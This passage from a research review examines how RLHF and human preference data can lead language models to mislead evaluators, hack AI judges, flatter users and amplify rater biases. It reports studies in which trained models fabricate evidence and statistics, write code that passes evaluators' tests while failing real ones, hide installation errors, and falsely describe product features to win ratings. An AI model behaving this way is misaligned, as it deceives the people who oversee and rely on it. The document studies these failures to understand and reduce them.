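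If the installation has only a 20 percent chance of success, however, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. That is worth 1, while trying to install CUDA is worth −1 on average. But an evaluator who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a hidden failure scores stopping at −5, because the log looks the same as if CUDA had failed and the error had been hidden. Trying to install CUDA without hiding errors still scores −1, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail.

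When Lang and colleagues ran these examples with synthetic evaluators, the learned behaviour switched at the predicted thresholds in nearly every case. These results confirm the calculations, but they are not evidence about how human evaluators behave.

Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, so it could infer true values from apparent ones. In three of four test settings, this produced the optimal policy where ordinary RLHF had not. But this method cannot always work. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the policy used the command that hides errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learner could then wrongly conclude that hiding errors is valuable in itself. In practice, nobody has a complete list of a real person's beliefs, though *Modeling Human Beliefs about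 AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores models that predict what a human would believe.

### Do language models learn to mislead their evaluators?

The most direct test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether ordinary training would make a model's wrong answers more convincing even if nobody intended it. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, with special prompts, data or rewards.

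One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. The models had about 7 billion parameters and went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning.

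For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier experiment, and the other from preference comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

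Then real people judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF, on 250 problems for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output, and both earned more money for correct judgments.

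| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, earlier human verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but accuracy hardly changed. The last column gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. This rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the reward model trained on earlier human verdicts, and by 18.3 on APPS. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

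Carelessness doesn't explain the rise. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the setting.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was often irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their tests. One of its programs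 passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the tests in APPS. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the tests in APPS.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is close to the comparison needed to show an added failure, because only the reward changed. On QuALITY, the comparison was imperfect because the reward for correctness did not depend on the argument. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, which by itself would make people accept fewer wrong answers.

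### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal RLHF with annotators.

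They first reproduced the QuALITY training with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even the published pre-RL model answered B to 88.5 percent of the questions.

The reason was in the code. During RL, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of the story, because the code cut the text to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no in 86 to 88 percent of cases.

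A policy in this position can do little more than guess and then defend the guess. The theorem's main condition also holds in an extreme form, since the judge observes almost nothing that determines whether the answer is correct.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 percent to 72 percent. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

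They attribute the reward hacking in the original entirely to the missing text, but their own follow-up test does not fully support that. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy returned to roughly chance, so the full story clearly mattered a lot for learning. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and they no longer saw that. The new model or the new prompt must therefore have made some difference, and they did not test the two separately. Their definition is also stricter than the original claim. Wen and colleagues argued that people approved more answers while accuracy barely changed, and a run with flat accuracy does not rule that out.

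The replication did not include the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors more convincing. It also left out the reward model trained on earlier human verdicts, although that model had not received the story either. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They found that the training code truncated about a third of the programming prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might reward dense, unreadable programs, but these problems are much less severe than the loss of the stories. They had little computing power, and each repaired run took about three days on eight high-end processors.

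Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage deliberately, because a person with a few minutes cannot check a long text against every answer and judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They also said the truncation was common in RL software and hard to avoid for developers with less computing power than the leading laboratories. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the paper had not explained either choice. An appendix to the paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so readers could not have worked out the setup from the appendix.

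The reply gives a reasonable defense of hiding the source from the reward model, but a weak one of truncating it for the policy. Hurried annotators may well rate an answer without reading the source, and a reward model that never sees it crudely imitates them. But human limitations don't explain why the policy had to answer questions about a text it had mostly not seen. A policy that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by being more persuasive, so the truncation probably exaggerated the effect.

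The results from the human evaluators are still some evidence, because the evaluators had the passage and a model trained against a judge without it became better at convincing them. The programming result also holds for now, since nobody has shown that the shortened prompts caused it. Together these results suggest that misleading behaviour can carry over from a weak automatic judge to real people, but they do not show how often this happens in well-built RLHF.

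Even if the original false-positive rates were right, better accuracy could offset the increase. Suppose people accept 46.7 percent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent afterward, as in the Chatbot Arena setting. If the model's error rate fell from 51 percent to 28 percent, the share of all questions on which people accept a wrong answer would fall from about 24 percent to about 20 percent, although the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

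### Explanations and artificial judges

People can also find wrong answers convincing when the model was not trained on human approval. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned people to groups of 25 that saw different kinds of explanation, and measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People judged more answers to be correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterward. False trust was lowest when they saw points both for and against the answer.

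The groups were small and the experiment did not train a model on the ratings, but it shows one way preference training could go wrong. If an explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right, a policy can earn more approval by explaining better without becoming more accurate.

AI judges have the same weakness, and experiments with them are easier to control. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a larger model judged the answers of small ones during training. The judge accepted one fluent solution that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 and getting 31 instead of 41. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points of accuracy when the reward came from the true answers, but its accuracy stayed flat when the reward came from the judge. A model with a third as many parameters made no clear gain with either reward, so the judge is not always the reason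 a model fails to improve.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an AI judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate as the policy trained against it. Debate between models prevented this decline. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) directly rewarded a model for persuasion as it played a prosecutor choosing what evidence to reveal to a judge. RL often made the model fabricate and misrepresent evidence more. Penalizing those tactics suppressed much of this behavior, and the model could still move the judge towards a conviction.

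A policy can exploit any judge that accepts convincing errors, so replacing the human annotator with a machine does not by itself remove this failure. The human adds the failure only in comparison with a check that distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, such as a test suite that actually covers the task.

### Judging advice after the outcome

An evaluator may read a whole conversation and still not know whether the advice was good, because that depends on what happens later. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the chat is partly rating how good they expect the product to be. The chatbot has influenced that expectation, so it can get a higher rating by making the product sound better than it is.

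Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best deal scored 1.

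In one experiment, the chatbots were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Llama model played the customers and rated the conversations. When the larger model gave its rating right after each conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training, but the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

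In the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rating came after the customer had made a decision and learned whether the product met the requirement. A simulation predicted this outcome independently of what the chatbot had said, so a false claim about a television's resolution could still sell it but could not make the outcome look better. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot still gains nothing by distorting the prediction. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together.

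They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who saw prepared responses in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Immediate ratings in training | Hindsight ratings in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at the end of the chat, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. But on average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Their satisfaction at the end of the chat also didn't correlate significantly with the true value of their decisions, while the satisfaction of people who used the other chatbot did.

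This is a cleaner test of timing than comparing one model before and after RLHF, because both chatbots started from the same model and were trained with the same method (DPO), and only the information available to the rater differed. But a language model gave the training ratings, so the experiment shows how people respond to the finished chatbots, not how chatbots trained on people's own ratings would behave. The shop also suits the method unusually well, because the table of features determines whether a purchase was good. Medical or career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

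Feedback given in hindsight can also miss some failures. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but people who bought nothing got no further information. If training worked the same way, a chatbot that exaggerated a product's merits would get a bad rating later, but if it talked a customer out of a suitable product, the customer might never find out.

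## Which habits of human raters end up in the model?

Raters may judge an answer badly even when they have everything they need to judge it well, because a confident tone or a familiar phrase is easier to assess than whether a claim is true. RLHF can pass such habits on to the model along with the raters' good judgement. The best known of these many habits is preferring answers that agree with the user.

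### Confidence and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers to score 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, which showed how much each kind lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A model trained on these scores would therefore gain more by refusing less often than by getting its facts right.

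The researchers then tested whether tone affects how well people spot errors. They used hidden instructions to make the models answer assertively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the errors in 1,500 outputs, and checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The main weakness is that the researchers treated their own marks as correct, though they acknowledge that these are not strictly unbiased.

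It is less certain that this habit carries over to the trained model. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Command had also learned from preference scores. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

The evidence on length is better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that on three tasks, rewards rose during RLHF largely because answers got longer. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still reported rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward, including in reward models trained to have no length bias.

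Raters are only partly to blame for length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer, and sometimes ask for one. Wu trained a reward model after swapping a random half of its labels, which left no information about anybody's preferences. The model's scores still rose with length (rank correlation 0.39). Rater preferences cannot explain that, so some of the length bias probably comes from the network or the training method.

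Human labels can even weaken a surface bias. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF with an earlier version trained without it. HH-RLHF is a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. On a scale of roughly −8 to 7, the bonus for eloquent text fell from 1.40 points in the earlier version to 0.81 in the later one, while harmless text went from a penalty of 0.85 to a bonus of 2.09.

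Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy. Raters are also known to give too much weight to the opening of an answer, a habit called prefix bias. *compar:IA* (2026), about the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may also assume a faster response is more reliable, but it does not estimate the effect.

### A taste for the familiar

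Chatbots often give much the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this to typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their work as showing that annotators tended to choose the answer to which a model without fine-tuning assigned a higher probability, even when the two answers were equally correct.

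A weak taste of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose it adds α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability to the reward, and let q be the reward for everything else. The ideal policy under RLHF then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q/β)

Suppose a model can tell five equally good jokes about coffee, and it tells one of them 40 percent of the time and the others 15 percent each. With α and β both at 0.1, raters would choose the common joke over any one of the others about 52 percent of the time, a preference few audits would detect. Training would square the starting probabilities and rescale them, so the common joke would rise to 64 percent and the others would fall to 9 percent each. If raters chose the common joke 57 percent of the time, its share would rise to 93 percent.

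*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training, using direct preference optimisation, reduced it. After the preference training, for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. But the two stages differ in method as well as in labels, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from the raters' taste.

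An AI judge would probably not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also reports that training after pretraining made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed which text it preferred as a judge. Verbalized sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is one remedy that works without retraining. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

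### Differences that raters miss

When raters split evenly between two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both the same reward. Perhaps the answers are equally good. But one of them may contain a serious mistake that takes effort to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases with a simple model of the rater:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

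The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing A and the probability of choosing B. The value of an answer is what the rater would conclude after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero if the rater notices none of the difference, and the default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the learned rewards still rank the answers correctly, and only their scale changes.

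If raters' attention varies between pairs, the fitted rewards can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority gets every pair right. In an example based on Xing's, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. C's faults are obvious beside B but hard to see beside A, so raters choose B over C 88 percent of the time but A over C only 60 percent. They also choose A over B 60 percent of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, and C's reward set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. B gets the higher reward because raters choose it over C much more often than they choose A over C. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of B against A by about 3.4.

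The same votes fit many combinations of value, attention and default, so neither more votes nor a different statistical method would solve the problem. Where attention is merely low, telling which answer is better takes a number of votes that grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number of votes needed.

The votes in this example also contain a pattern that a researcher can check for. If each answer had a single reward, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, because (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

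Xing looked for such loops in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and more than 3.5 percent only one time in twenty. Giving each model a single score therefore cannot reproduce these votes exactly, although the misfit is small. The result weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p rises from 0.008 to 0.06). The loops may not come from inattention, since the votes combine different people and prompts.

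Recording how long people take to choose might help distinguish near ties from hidden differences. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. This may not hold for rating chatbots, because someone who overlooks a subtle mistake could decide just as quickly as someone who sees an obvious one.

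### Raters who want different things

Loops can also appear when every rater is careful and consistent but the raters disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the cause "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value by reading about it and the other 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But an answer that leaves it out wins 80 percent of comparisons, which gives it a lead of about 1.39 in reward. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy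 would multiply the odds of leaving the grant out by about a million.

Comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. If people could reliably give numerical scores, averaging them would favour mentioning the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong preferences is not always better, because a small group with extreme wishes could then dominate.

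With more than two answers, a standard reward model provably ranks them by Borda count if the data cover all pairs equally. Borda count is a voting rule based on the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Suppose 60 percent of raters like a direct answer best, then a hedged one, then a refusal. The other 40 percent like the hedged answer best, then the refusal, then the direct answer. The reward model ranks the hedged answer first because it wins an average of 70 percent of its comparisons, while the direct answer wins 60 percent, even though most raters like the direct answer best.

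| Answer | Against direct | Against hedged | Against refusal | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The hedged answer gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the direct one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the outcome depends on which answers the policy produced. Without a refusal among them, the direct answer would have won. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority claimed to prefer refusals to hedged answers, the average for hedged answers would fall to 40 percent and the direct answer would come first.

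Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing rating standards on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged about half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the comparisons is not given the standard used for each one. The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4 percent of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 3.7 percent of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on both did so 25.1 percent of the time.

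Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where the labels conflict. Using the bottom of the range as the reward cut the rate to 13.4 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. They did not train a chatbot with it.

### Judgements that change

A single rater can also be inconsistent. Wu tested for choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They noticed only 18 of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the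 other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This does not mean that 91 percent of preferences are arbitrary. In 69 cases the reasons people gave matched the answer they had really chosen, and in only 42 did they clearly draw on the substitute. The page also showed one answer at a time, so people had nothing to compare it with. More worryingly, the participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. But this measures disagreement between people, and Wu did not ask the same people to judge the same pairs twice.

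In a separate simulation, Wu randomly swapped some of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger one.

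Halving every gap would have the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, so it would weaken training without misdirecting it. Errors on close comparisons did more harm. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller reward model disagreed with the one trained on clean labels on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent after random swaps. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs too, but the experiment on human raters did not test this.

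Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people may rate a greeting or a routine fact only because the task requires a rating. They recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty.

Working conditions might shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move on to practical help. If so, the preference should grow with exposure to distressing material. Models trained on these annotators' ratings should also show the comforting style mainly on prompts about grief or loneliness, and hardly at all on factual questions. The proposal is a framework for an audit and is still untested. Outsiders would need companies' private records to test the first prediction, and a comforting style could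 equally be a deliberate design choice.

### A bias that travels with quality

A bias can also grow when raters choose the better answer every time. In RLHF, the model being trained usually writes the answers that people compare. If its good answers share an irrelevant trait, people who choose those answers also select the trait, and the labels don't record why they chose them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can then amplify the trait. Despite the paper's title, the model doesn't have to intend this for it to happen.

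To create an extreme case, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a bad answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the best answer mentioned AI in 41.2 percent of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1 percent. When 20 people judged the answers to 1,000 of the prompts, the figures were 36.1 and 1.3 percent.

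When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers with similar content, it ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79.4 percent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the one with "AI" a higher score 76.9 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20 to 60 percent and also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a tendency towards self-preservation.

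Further tests separated two routes by which the bias can spread:

- **Through the policy.** Four independent reward models, none of which favoured the word in otherwise similar answers, still selected more answers with it, because those were the good ones.
- **Through the data.** Two ordinary models, in which the word had no connection with quality, mentioned AI more often after training on the biased comparisons. The rate rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other.

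The known remedies mostly trade quality for less bias. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. With one, more than 90 percent of answers beat the original model's, but every answer mentioned AI. With the other two, only 59 and 67 percent of answers mentioned AI, but only 64 and 70 percent beat the original model's. Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy and repeating the process suppressed most of the bias by the fifth round, when quality also improved more slowly. A detector that looked for two distinct clusters of answers had a false-positive rate of 56 percent.

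How often this happens in ordinary training is unknown. The answers without the word told users to do harmful things, so the difference in quality was far larger than a developer would normally see. But even when the answers with the word were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0 to 33.2 percent. The share did not rise when the two kinds were equally good.

Replacing people with an AI judge would not prevent this, since GPT-4.1 supplied the labels in the main experiment. A developer who suspects a trait can test the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in that trait. But the four independent reward models would have passed that test, so the developer also has to check whether the policy's good answers have the trait more often than its bad ones.

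## Does human preference data make models sycophantic?

Human preference data can make a chatbot more sycophantic. In the usual explanation, annotators reward answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and RLHF makes the chatbot agree more. But researchers who followed open models through training found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began, and the preference data for those models came almost entirely from other models.

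### The usual account

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more when users said they liked it or had written it. Accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

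To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, then used logistic regression to predict the person's choice from those features. The regression predicted 71.3 percent of choices correctly on new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

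If the user is wrong, an answer cannot both match the user's belief and be true, so the result depends on which of these is preferred more strongly for that prompt. This may explain why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased as Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly against the reward model for Claude 2.

Sharma and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Claude 2's reward model picked less truthful answers than it did when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. This comes close to a test for an added failure, because only the reward differed. But people supplied only part of that reward model's training data, and the researchers concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

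### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out exactly when optimisation makes a model agree more. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Let b stand for 1/β, so that a larger b means more optimisation pressure. The ideal RLHF policy weights answers by e^(b·r), so the probability of agreement changes by

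Cov(A, e^(b·r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's answers, and Z is the average of e^(b·r) over the same answers. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average e^(b·r) than correcting ones. The formula works for any other behaviour if A marks the answers that show it.

An equivalent formula is easier to calculate with. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, the trained policy agrees with probability

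p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(b·r) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones.

Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. For simplicity, let every agreeing answer have a reward of 1 and every correcting answer a reward of 0. Then m₁ is e^b and m₀ is 1.

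| Agreement before training | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 10 (β = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The raters' bias is the same in both rows. At low pressure, a model that almost always corrects the user is fairly safe from this bias, because it gives few agreeing answers for training to reinforce. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would lose this protection completely.

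When pressure is weak, e^(b·r) is close to 1 + b·r, and only the average rewards matter. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Stronger pressure gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so agreement can fall even when its average reward is higher. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 19 in 20 correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the twentieth, an unusually clear explanation, has a reward of 5. Correcting answers then average only 0.25. At b = 0.3, a model that starts at 30 percent agreement rises to 33 percent. At b = 1, it falls to 12 percent because the clear explanations get most of the weight.

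The average gap depends only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. When raters choose between two agreeing answers, their choice doesn't show whether they would prefer either one to a correction. To check a dataset for this bias, a developer could take the mixed pairs, convert the raters' preference for the agreeing answer in each into log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well, a positive average means the reward favours agreement.

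Even if raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons, training on their preferences may not make a model more sycophantic. Consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs. In the other tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous, they choose it only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation would make the model agree less.

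### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues compared how three open reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored agreeing and accurate answers. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. For each of the three reward models, the answers written to support the user had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

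The reward was higher for a falsehood on many prompts, but it was higher for the correction on most, so the overall effect of training could go either way. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or enthusiasm, so some of the gap could come from other rater habits, such as a preference for confident answers.

They then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. A larger N made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. Because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, this result mainly shows that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's.

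Best-of-N also uses only the ranking of the answers, so a small reward gap can have a large effect. In the example where the model starts at 30 percent agreement, picking the best of four answers would raise agreement to 76 percent, because one agreeing answer among the four would be enough to win. The result would be the same whether the reward gap was 0.01 or 1.

### Sycophancy before preference training

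If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic just before it than just after. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this with SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), three open model families whose developers had published a version from each stage of training.

They used three tests. In the factual test, the model answered a maths or medical question and the user objected, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones. In the opinion test, users described their views on philosophy, politics or language research and asked the model for its own. A score of 50 percent is neutral. The social test used personal questions and measured how often the model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance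 or accepted the user's assumptions.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
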